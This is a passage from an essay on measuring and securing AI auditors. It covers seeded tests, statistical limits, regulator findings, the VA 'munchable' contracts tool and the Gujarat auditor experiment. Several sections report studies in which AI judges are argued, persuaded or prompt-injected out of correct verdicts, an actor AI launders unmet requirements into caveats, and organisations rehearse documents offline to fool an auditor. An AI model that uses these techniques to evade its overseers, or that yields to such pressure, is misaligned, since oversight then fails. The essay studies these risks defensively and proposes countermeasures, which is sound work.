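An ordinary program had the same problem. Panda's program raised no false alarms with 15 fixed rules, but it found only about half of the planted errors. With 30 rules, it found all of them but also flagged every clean account.

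Real frauds are harder to find than changed numbers. In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) collected material from 84 companies in enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They showed eight models 294 passages in which companies had misled investors about their performance, and asked whether each was misleading. GPT-5.5 recognised 4% as misleading, and the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, recognised 24.5%.

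This test was hard because the models saw each passage alone. A sentence that attributes higher revenue to strong demand reads the same whether the sales were real or invented, and a good accountant might also decline to call it misleading without seeing the books. The low scores therefore reflect a lack of access at least as much as a lack of intelligence. The test also included no honest passages, so it didn't measure false alarms, and a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%.

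Something similar happened in another of the benchmark's tasks, where models saw the original and corrected figures for 34 results, along with management's explanation of each, and judged whether the explanation was right. Every explanation was wrong, and most models scored 100%, but their accounts of the true cause had little in common with the reference answers. A third, more informative task asked models to choose among five types of fraud based on a description of the misconduct. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52% correct, while always choosing the most common type would have scored 37%.

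GPT-5.5, which was tested in both studies, flagged all of Panda's clean accounts but only 4% of the misleading passages in the other study. An error rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions and evidence tested, and a buyer can't assume it holds for another.

An auditor also has to explain its findings well enough for people to check them. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models could find planted errors when they had earlier data for comparison, but struggled to explain the errors fully or relate them to accounting standards. Checking a finding, which we assumed above takes an hour, could take ten minutes with a precise explanation or a day without one.

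Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The tests are more useful for showing how a measurement can mislead. A study without clean files would have ranked seven useless auditors among the best, and one without violations would have favoured an auditor that never reports anything.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

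In 2025 the American government used AI to review contracts without first measuring the AI's errors. ProPublica obtained the code, which the engineer Sahil Lavingia had written for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk. The tool was supposed to find inessential contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Lavingia had no experience in government or health care and finished the first version on his second day.

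The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. It valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. The models were old and cheap, and they were given only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. ProPublica also found that Lavingia's instructions did not define important terms such as "core medical/benefits".

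The VA said its staff, including contracting experts, reviewed every decision several times. Lavingia said no contract ended without human review and that VA staff later corrected the tool's errors. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations or that they were all mistakes. But human review works only if reviewers have enough time, and before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract. One email limited them to 255 characters.

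Outsiders still can't calculate the tool's false-alarm rate, because they don't know what happened to most of the contracts it flagged. According to ProPublica, Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had listed.

Lavingia could have found the wrong values with little work by comparing 300 randomly chosen contracts with the public databases. If the tool misread only 1 value in 100, this check would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Nobody could have checked the label "munchable" this way, because nobody had written down what would make it correct.

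### What audit regulators have found

Accounting firms have used automated tools for years. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, examined how the six largest firms approve such tools. It found that all six tested tools before using them, but none formally measured the effect on audit quality. The firms mainly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, usually for licensing purposes.

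The firms supplied most of this information in 2024, when few of their tools used generative AI to gather audit evidence, and they may have improved since. But the gap matters because testing a tool before release, on examples its testers chose, doesn't show whether the auditors who use it find more misstatements.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. CalCPA, an association of accountants in California, reports that PCAOB staff found firms using generative AI mostly for administration and research, such as drafting memos. Accounting Today reports that inspectors have been meeting firms to learn where they use AI. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms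 needed guidance on validating models. Measuring AI's effect on audit quality also requires agreement on what audit quality is, and the PCAOB speech *In the Arena* argued that the profession still needed a definition.

The best-known proxy for audit quality is the share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB finds that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms combined, this share fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in 2025, and at EY it fell from 28% to 5%. In a statement quoted in *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), EY attributed its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI.

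CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' combined improvement at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that inspections may have become more lenient, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings in a confidential process. If the inspectors' standard changed in the same year as the firms' technology, the deficiency rate can't show the technology's effect. A firm could measure that effect by randomly assigning an AI tool to some of its audits and having the same inspectors review all the audits without knowing which had used it.

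These figures also show that human auditors make mistakes, so an AI auditor doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. But they don't measure how often auditors miss errors, because an auditor can gather too little evidence about accounts that happen to be correct.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) has since described how firms might test newer tools. It ties the amount of human review to how well a tool performs in testing and how much the audit relies on it. In one example, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor still reads the minutes. In another, a tool reads a company's sales contracts, gives each a risk score, and selects those above a threshold for detailed testing. Nobody checks how the tool classified each contract, so the firm depends much more on its earlier tests of the tool.

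Lowering the threshold in the second example catches more of the risky contracts but gives people more to check. The guidance tells auditors to watch for signs that contracts below the threshold are riskier than expected. It would be safer to test some of those contracts at random as well, because a firm that examines only what its tool selects will learn about the false alarms but very little about the risky contracts the tool missed.

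### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a trial in which people plant violations in the records and measure how many the auditor finds. It is the most direct way to measure misses, because the testers know the right answers. A test might go as follows:

1. A team that did not build the auditor copies a set of real records, plants violations in some copies and leaves the others alone.
2. The auditor examines all the copies without any sign of which ones the team has changed.
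3. The team counts the planted violations that the auditor missed.
4. People check everything else the auditor reported, since the original records may contain real violations that nobody knew about. Whatever turns out to be innocent counts as a false alarm.

To test an auditor on the claim about written reasoning, the team could alter a developer's reward code so that it received the reasoning as plain text, as a summary, or as a score computed by an earlier filter. The team should report the miss rate separately for each, because an auditor that found every plain-text case but missed every score would still have a respectable average.

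The hardest part is making planted violations resemble real ones. Panda's first set of planted errors contained an accidental clue. Raising a figure of $532 million by 0.5% gave $534.66 million, which stood out in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered numbers, the share of errors that Claude Sonnet 4 found fell from 100% to 79%.

Rounding removed the clue, but Panda's planted errors still differ from fraud in a more important way, because they made the accounts inconsistent and someone committing fraud tries to avoid that. Liu and colleagues point out that the figures in fraudulent reports can be internally consistent. An auditor could therefore find every planted error in a test and still miss a company that had invented a customer and its invoices.

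Former investigators could make the tests more realistic by basing planted violations on closed cases and changing all the related records, including emails and calendars. The team can then check for accidental clues by running the files through a simple program that uses only superficial features, such as file dates, length and formatting. If the program can pick out the altered files, the auditor may be relying on the same clues. Even a realistic set of past violations won't represent attempts to deceive the auditor by people who have studied it, so those attempts require separate tests.

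### Human re-audits and parallel running

People can also re-audit a random sample of the cases that the AI auditor examined, which tests it on real violations instead of planted ones. Measuring false alarms this way takes little work, because people need to check only the cases the auditor reported. The method is much worse at measuring misses when violations are rare. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example had missed all 20 violations, and people re-audited 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions. There would be an 82% chance that their sample contained no violations, so the auditor would probably pass despite having found none.

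Sampling more heavily where violations are likely helps human reviewers find the ones the auditor missed. They could take half their sample from cases the auditor found suspicious but did not report, and half from everything else, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They need the second half because the worst misses may be cases the auditor did not find suspicious.

Running the AI auditor alongside an ordinary audit gives a fuller comparison. The FRC notes that when firms release a tool to a few teams before full approval, those teams often also carry out the usual procedures in full. The AI and the human auditors should work separately until both have recorded their findings.

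The overlap between what an AI auditor and human auditors find gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Suppose the AI finds 18 real violations and the people find 12, of which 9 are the same. The people found half of the AI's 18, so they may have found about half of all the violations, which puts the total at about 24. Together the two audits found 21, leaving about three undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the violations the AI finds are no easier for people to find than the ones it misses. In practice some violations are hard for everyone to find, so the two audits probably missed more than the estimate suggests.

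Parallel running is expensive because it saves no labour while it lasts. It is also slow to produce evidence about rare violations, since an honest company may have none in a given year.

### Replaying Enron

Testers can avoid waiting for outcomes by running the auditor on old cases whose outcome is already known, as Forethought suggests doing with Enron's emails. Investigators have established much of what happened at Enron, so testers don't have to plant wrongdoing for the auditor to find.

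But a language model has almost certainly read about Enron. Its training text probably included news reports, court documents, business school cases and some of the emails themselves. When it sees a message from Andrew Fastow about a partnership, it may report fraud because its training text described the fraud. It would have no such record of how things turned out at a company it was auditing today, so even a perfect score on Enron would be weak evidence of how well it would do at that company. Panda cites a 2025 experiment by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which altering the figures in financial statements reduced the accuracy of models' predictions to chance, which suggests that the models had been relying on memory.

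Changing the names would probably not disguise Enron, because a model could still recognise an energy trading company whose finance director ran partnerships that did business with it. A better test would change the facts, using a second archive in which the partnerships paid fair prices, the board received full information, and the losses appeared in the accounts. If the auditor still reports fraud, it is remembering Enron or reacting to suspicious-looking details, and its success on the original archive is little evidence that it can detect fraud.

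Cases that became public after a model's training data ended are safer to test it on, but only until the next model is trained on them. Regulators' files from unpublished investigations are a better source. Regulators could keep some of these as a permanent private test, run it inside a sealed environment, and publish only the scores. The test should include investigations that cleared the company, because an auditor that flags every company would do well on a collection of famous scandals. The misleading passages in AuditFraudBench have the same defect.

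### How many tests are enough

An auditor that passes every test may still have a substantial miss rate if the tests were few. Suppose its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

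After 300 tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be 1%. Some advocates of AI oversight hope for 99.99% reliability, which means a miss rate of at most 0.01%. Supporting that figure requires about 30,000 tests without a miss, or about 47,000 if the auditor misses one.

The same rule applies to false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 raised none on Panda's 43 clean accounts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/43, or 7%. Panda's slightly different formula gives an upper limit of 8.2%. At that rate, the model would make about 8,200 false accusations in 100,000 innocent decisions. The test showed that this model was much better than the others, but not that it was good enough to use.

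Running 30,000 tests would cost about $300 to $1,400 at the prices Panda paid, which were roughly $1 to $5 to put a model through 108 sets of accounts. Tests with whole archives would cost far more. The main expense is creating the violations. If an expert needs an hour to plant each one convincingly, 30,000 would take about 17 years of full-time work.

A language model could write the test violations faster, but the tests might then no longer be independent. If it produces 30,000 violations by changing the names and dates in 50 basic stories, an auditor that understands those 50 stories will pass every test, and the evidence will be closer to what 50 tests provide than to what 30,000 would. By the same rule, passing 50 independent tests supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 6%.

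False alarms are easier to measure than misses because ordinary records contain plenty of innocent cases. If 1 decision in 5,000 breaks a rule, 30,000 real decisions will contain only about six violations, and people need to check only the decisions the auditor flags. Testing might therefore show that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%, but not that the miss rate is below 1% or 2%. That would be enough to trust most of the auditor's accusations where violations are fairly common, but not to treat a lack of accusations as proof of good conduct.

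### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the model version tested. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of Panda's clean accounts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model from the same company, flagged all 43 under the same instructions. A firm that switched to the newer model and kept the old test certificate would have replaced its best auditor with one that flagged every clean account.

The FRC's 2026 guidance lists reasons to reapprove a tool, including an update that materially changes its performance, a new use, signs of trouble, and the passage of time. An earlier FRC review found that firms usually relied on the person responsible for a tool to notice when it needed reapproval. Only one of the six firms required reapproval at least every three years, and three years is a very long time for a language model. A supplier may also update a model without the audit firm asking. The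 parties can prevent unnoticed changes by fixing the version in their agreement and using attestation to confirm that this version is running.

Changes to the instructions, the search tools or the format of the records can matter as much as a new model, as the effect of rounding showed. Repeating 30,000 tests after every change would be impractical, but a few tests can reveal a large failure. An auditor that has begun to flag half of all innocent files has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of clearing ten in a row. A firm could run a few dozen secret tests on the day of any change, withdraw the auditor if it fails, and run the full set before anyone relies on its reports again. The firm would need to replace the secret tests regularly, because developers who see the results may adjust the auditor to those files.

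## Whether the audited organisation can steer the auditor

An auditor's error rates in a seeded test may not hold in a real audit, because the audited organisation wants a particular answer and can often reply before the verdict is final.

### Error, evidence and presentation

An organisation steers the auditor when its own efforts move the verdict in its favour. An honest error by the auditor doesn't depend on what the organisation wants. For example, an auditor that misreads a certain kind of table will misread it at guilty and innocent companies alike.

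An audited organisation can legitimately steer its auditor with evidence. Suppose an auditor reports that a training filter read a model's written reasoning, and the developer produces launch settings showing that the filter was switched off. If the settings are genuine, the auditor should change its verdict. If the developer replies only that such filters are common and that its safety team is comfortable with this one, it is steering the auditor through presentation, because the facts have not changed.

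Presentation can mislead an auditor even when nobody intends it to. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers given without an explanation, but only 29.7% of the same answers given with a plausible one. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than ordinary explanations.

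The models also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An auditor affected this way would miss more violations and raise fewer false alarms, and anyone who tracked only its accuracy would hardly notice the change. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient towards wrong answers in the main test, so buyers can look for models that resist the effect.

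### Krishnan's experiment

In 2026 the writer Rohit Krishnan tested whether one AI system could talk another out of a correct objection, and published the results in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* The 150 cases concerned procurement, exceptions to access rules, and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and weaknesses. In every case the audited system, which Krishnan calls the actor, had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. Each case went through these steps:

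1. The actor wrote a packet containing its decision and the evidence for it.
2. The auditor gave a first verdict.
3. In most versions of the experiment, the actor replied.
4. The auditor gave a final verdict.
5. A scorer checked whether the reply contained new admissible evidence and whether the evidence supported the final verdict.

Krishnan counted a failure when the auditor called a decision suspicious or noncompliant, then called it compliant, with or without caveats, even though the actor had supplied no new admissible evidence. This happened in 12% of cases. The rate fell to 4% when the auditor's instructions reminded it to stay independent and rely on evidence. In 25 cases where the actor could not reply, the auditor never wrongly found a decision compliant.

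In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model for release. The model's overall score was high enough, but it did worse at supporting small businesses. Under the policy, this weakness mattered unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved way of reducing it. The auditor correctly objected. In an unscripted reply, the actor conceded part of the point and suggested certifying the model with an explicit disclosure and leaving the weakness to follow-up testing. Krishnan calls the resulting failure "caveat laundering" because an unmet requirement becomes a caveat, which is then treated as permission.

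The failures that remained after the reminder were mostly in the model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. An actor that knows which question the auditor hasn't settled can aim its reply at that question. But hiding the auditor's reasoning would also make it harder for an innocent organisation to answer the objection.

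The experiment is suggestive but small. If the auditor's true failure rate without a reply were 11%, it would still have no failures in 25 cases about 5% of the time. The effect of the reminder is also uncertain, because Krishnan does not report how many cases included it. If 50 cases had the reminder and 50 did not, the rates of 4% and 12% would mean two and six failures, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The cases were also deliberately borderline, so some of the verdicts scored as false may have been defensible.

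### Other tests of AI judges under pressure

An AI auditor might change its verdict when someone argues against it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, compare pairs of chatbot answers and then asked them to reconsider. The models almost never changed their verdicts after a neutral request, but they reversed 49% of their verdicts when the request argued for the other answer. Of the reversals that Dutta and Moharir could classify, 64% were harmful.

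In a second test, the challenge favoured an answer chosen regardless of the model's first verdict. The challenges made the models unstable, and 19% of verdicts changed, but the models moved towards the favoured answer no more than they did after a neutral request.

Even if challenges reverse an AI auditor's verdicts only at random, they help a guilty organisation, because it will contest only the verdicts that go against it. If a fifth of challenges succeed, an organisation that contests every correct finding of a violation will escape about a fifth of them, while nobody contests the verdicts that missed a violation. A regulator could offset this by having someone challenge the favourable verdicts just as hard.

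Newer models have also changed their verdicts when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge, for example, whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. When another AI system adapted its arguments over ten rounds, 62% to 91% changed. Most of the changes were for the worse, including 70% of those produced by the adaptive persuader. The researchers had chosen difficult items, but the adaptive persuader was about as effective on an ordinary sample from one dataset.

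Repeating one mild objection changed few more verdicts after the second round, while the adaptive persuader kept changing more until the end. Allowing an organisation one written reply to each objection is therefore safer than allowing an open-ended conversation.

The test closest to a real audit had a more reassuring result. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), AI models played an accountant estimating a company's reserves, such as the money it should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then told the model, without giving any argument, that its estimate was too high or too low. The experiment included 9,050 of these messages across 12 combinations of model and settings.

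When the client's finance chief pushed for a figure closer to management's, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gave way. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave way in about a third of trials. A hint about a job at the client made the models less willing to revise their estimates, and most of the stronger models reported it as a threat to their independence. But many models gave way to the accounting firm's own partner, a colleague and a reviewer from another firm. The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 usually moved only towards the more cautious figure.

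Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one. An organisation might therefore sway the auditor more with an opinion from an apparently neutral expert than with its own protest, so the auditor needs to know who commissioned any outside opinion it receives. The finance chief in this experiment gave no reasons for disagreeing, whereas Krishnan's actor argued its case, so the models' resistance here doesn't establish that they can resist a good argument for a bad conclusion.

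The rates in these studies are not directly comparable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that changing the layout of one such test reversed the measured difference between two models. People also change their minds after a reply. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that at a large AI conference, 17% to 23% of reviewers' scores rose after authors responded and only about 1% fell. Some of those increases were surely deserved, since *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that clarifications backed by evidence were more likely to raise scores than vague defences.

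### The cost of a stubborn auditor

Every case in Krishnan's experiment should have ended in an unfavourable verdict, so an auditor that never revised its verdicts would have scored perfectly. In a real audit, such an auditor would never correct its false alarms.

Models that resist pressure often resist good evidence too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user or by a source described as reliable. On half the questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the source 27%. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98%. A regulator that chose Opus 5 because it resists pressure would get an auditor that also ignored most well-supported corrections.

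Training can make this trade-off worse. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, one version of Llama gave way 33 percentage points less often, but it became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. Tests of an auditor should therefore include both replies that offer no new evidence and replies that contain a genuine correction.

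Even an empty challenge can be useful if it makes the model think again. In Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, a small model called Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions and then heard that its answer seemed wrong. With enough room to reason, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the correction rate and k the rate of abandoning right answers, accuracy changes by

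(1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, so it gained 5.7 percentage points. An auditor that was right 95% of the time at first, and corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates, would lose about 10.8 points because it would have far more right answers to abandon. A better model would probably have better rates, but if the rates stay the same, challenges become riskier as the auditor's initial accuracy rises. It is safer for the auditor to reconsider every verdict before the organisation sees any of them, so that the organisation can't choose which ones get a second look.

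### When a verdict may change

Krishnan proposes a rule for changing verdicts. If the auditor first objected that a requirement was unproven, it may switch to "compliant" only if the organisation supplies admissible evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why.

This rule would have prevented the model card failure, where the actor offered only promises. But if the rule requires new evidence, it would also block some good replies.

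Suppose a company's policy requires a majority of the directors with no interest in a deal to approve it. The board has nine directors, and the minutes record four votes in favour. The auditor reports a violation because four is not a majority of nine. The company replies that, according to the same minutes, three directors had declared an interest, so only six count. Four is a majority of six, so the auditor should change its verdict. Yet the company has supplied no new evidence, because the auditor already had the minutes. The auditor also has no reason to withdraw the requirement, since the deal did need a majority. Krishnan recognises the problem and notes that new evidence might even be the same facts analysed differently.

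The rule needs a third way to change a verdict, for replies that identify a specific mistake in the auditor's reasoning. A separate model could reduce the reply to its bare claim, in this case that three of the nine directors had declared an interest and don't count. A fresh copy of the auditor, or a person, could then check that claim against the minutes and the policy without reading the rest of the reply. The company's correction would pass because its truth doesn't depend on its wording. The promise in the model-card case would fail because "we will test this later" doesn't meet the policy, however the actor phrases it. Nobody has measured how well this would work on harder cases, where people disagree about what the bare claim is.

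The auditor's power to withdraw a requirement is the weakest part of the rule, because an auditor that has been persuaded to withdraw one can still write plausible reasons for doing so. In Wang's experiment, models that changed their estimates usually recalculated them from the case file and seldom mentioned the person who had objected, so the record looked like independent reasoning. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that AI judges often invented evidence for verdicts of "compliant". Models may also disregard their own written objections. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave one-sided verdicts on 33 claims with mixed evidence, although its own notes listed evidence for the other side in 23 of those cases.

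Telling the model to follow the rule is not enough. Lee found that an instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B, and Krishnan's reminder left a failure rate of 4%. An ordinary program could enforce much of the rule by keeping a list of objections and blocking a "compliant" verdict while any is open. It could also expose invented quotations by searching the files for every passage the auditor quotes. A person could review each withdrawn objection with access to the whole exchange, not just the auditor's final explanation.

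When the criterion is exact, the model doesn't need to give the verdict. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) studied sales calls in which the seller said a deal fitted the customer's budget and timetable. In 31 cases the company's records contradicted the seller. Seven models that read only the transcripts approved 87% to 97% of these deals, partly because they lacked the records. But when a small model also received the records, it raised so many false objections that its fully correct answers fell from 41 in 100 to 18.

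Results were better when a model extracted the facts, such as quantities and the stated budget, and ordinary code compared them with the price list and the installation policy. This method caught 28 of the 31 bad deals. Two of the stronger models gained only 2 to 5 percentage points from leaving the calculation to code. The method would suit the directors' vote, where code can count the eligible directors, but it wouldn't help an auditor decide whether a warning to the board was clear enough.

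### Text written for the auditor

The audited files may contain text written only to influence the AI auditor, such as a passage in a report, an email or a comment in computer code. This can work because the model doesn't reliably distinguish its instructions from the evidence it reads. When the text acts as an instruction, researchers call this prompt injection. A human reader might find such a passage odd and ignore it, but an AI auditor may read millions of pages that no person will ever check.

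The auditor's designers can limit the damage from planted text by having one model read each file and answer narrow questions about it, while a second model sees only those answers and decides the verdict. They can also remove or neutrally reword a suspicious passage and run the audit again. If the verdict changes although the facts haven't, a person should look at the file. Planting text is also risky for the organisation, because the passage stays in the files as evidence of an attempt to deceive.

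Cai and colleagues found that ordinary explanations were enough to make models more lenient, so a filter for hostile instructions would not catch everything that can sway an auditor. An organisation could gain leniency by writing unusually thorough justifications for its worst decisions. One defence is for the auditor to record what it can establish from logs, payments and other direct traces before it opens any document that explains them.

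### Open or secret weights

The audited organisation and the regulator both need to trust the auditor's model, and the simplest way to provide that trust is to publish its weights. Each can then test its own copy for bias and confirm through attestation that the same model ran in the audit. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation is impractical, and may be impossible, if the model's weights are secret.

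They also point out the drawback that anyone with a copy of the auditor can prepare misleading inputs offline. An organisation could keep rewriting a document and testing it on its own copy until it got the verdict it wanted, and the regulator would see only the final draft. If each draft independently had a 1% chance of turning an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one, 300 drafts would give the organisation about a 95% chance of finding one that worked.

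Keeping the weights secret prevents this private rehearsal but makes the auditor harder to trust. A regulator could have trained the model to be harsh towards one company, and that company could not examine it. Attestation could still show that the same secret model ran every time, but not that the model was fair. Secrecy also becomes less effective with use, because the organisation learns a little from each official verdict about what the auditor accepts.

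The organisation can't tailor its records to the auditing model if it deposits hashes of them before anyone announces which open model will read them. The parties could then draw the model at random from an agreed list. Once the organisation knows the model, it can still rehearse its later replies. In a recurring audit, the parties would also have to keep changing models and test each new one for accuracy.

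Another option is to have five models from different companies vote on each verdict, so a document must mislead at least three of them. Voting gives less protection if the models share weaknesses. In *Jagged Judges*, models from different companies were often vulnerable to the same kinds of pressure, and their vulnerabilities sometimes overlapped as much as those of models from the same company.

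The organisation could also inspect a secret model in a sealed environment by testing it for bias on a limited number of files. A neutral party should choose those files, because even 200 tries with documents the organisation chose itself would give it an 87% chance of at least one success, if each try had the same 1% chance. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that an open model could help verify a private one in such an environment.

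Open weights are riskiest when the audited organisation is an AI developer, which has the computers and expertise to rehearse on a large scale. A small policy group would find rehearsal harder, but it would be less able to inspect a secret model and might have to rely on someone else's inspection. In an audit of top management, the board can usually keep the model secret from the executives, because it doesn't need their agreement on who reads the company's records.

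## Who builds, chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An organisation that built, chose or pays for its auditor may get a favourable report even if it can't persuade the auditor. A regulator or rival with the same control over the auditor could get an unfavourable one.

### Six kinds of control

An auditor is independent if nobody with a stake in the result controls it. Control over a human accountant comes mostly from hiring and paying them, while control over an AI auditor comes from six tasks, which six different parties may perform.

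| Task | What an interested party could do with it |
|---|---|
| Training the model | Make it lenient towards one organisation or one kind of conduct |
| Selecting it | Try several models and choose the most lenient |
| Paying for it | Reward suppliers for favourable reports, or pay for too little computing to read everything |
| Writing its instructions | Narrow the questions, or define a breach so that little counts as one |
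| Running it | Repeat the audit until the answer is convenient |
| Replacing it | Drop an auditor that reports a problem |

Letting the audited company control one part of an audit is often enough to compromise it. Suppose a regulator trains, pays for and runs the auditor but lets an AI developer define "training run". If the definition leaves out runs shorter than a day, the auditor will never see faults that occur only in those runs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two real cases involving companies that sell hiring software. Pymetrics helped to frame the questions in its own audit, and HireVue controlled both the scope of its audit and the publicity about the results.

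Forethought's design also gives the audited organisation a say, because both parties engage the auditor and agree on its questions. This is safe if the other party wants to find violations and can refuse a lenient auditor. It offers much less protection if both parties would benefit from a clean report, as a developer and an investor might just before they sell shares to the public.

### The Gujarat experiment

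The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study chose and paid the private firms that audited them. The regulator certified auditors, could strike off any that filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000.

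The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever it reported.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
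4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to recheck some plants under the old system, where about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The gap was especially clear for particles in the plants' smoke, where auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit and the return visits found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% on the return visits.

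The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from better auditors.

Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell.

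The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, and a regulator that copied only one shouldn't expect an 80% improvement. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks its work, and an auditor whose work is checked still profits from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose whom to hire.

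### What carries over to an AI

A bonus won't make an AI auditor more careful, because it has no career to protect and no fee to earn, but money can influence the company that supplies it. The supplier decides which model to offer, how much computing to use on each file and how strong the evidence must be before the system reports a problem, and it can make these choices to please whoever pays. Random assignment, a central pool and pay based on accuracy should therefore apply to suppliers and to the people who run the system.

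Random assignment may matter even more with AI because a company can shop for a lenient auditor so easily. A plant in Gujarat had to judge an audit firm's leniency by its reputation, but a company could run ten auditing models on its own files over a weekend and hire one that found nothing. If each model independently has a 10% chance of missing a particular violation, the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real models share many of their errors, so the true figure would be lower. Developers could do this under the White House accord because each hires its own auditor.

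An AI auditor's contract should specify the model version and how much the auditor must read, which would serve the same purpose as the fixed fee. Otherwise, suppliers competing on price can save money by having the auditor read fewer files or use a smaller model.

Return visits are the easiest part to copy, since people can re-audit a random sample of the AI's cases. A human auditor may behave better just because a check is possible, but a model with a fixed version and no memory won't. Checking the model reveals more, however, because an error found at one company may occur wherever the same version is used. The supplier can then correct it everywhere, and regulators can reopen earlier audits.

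### Enron's auditor and the oversight board

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. Raji and colleagues report that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing the client, are widely seen as contributing to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

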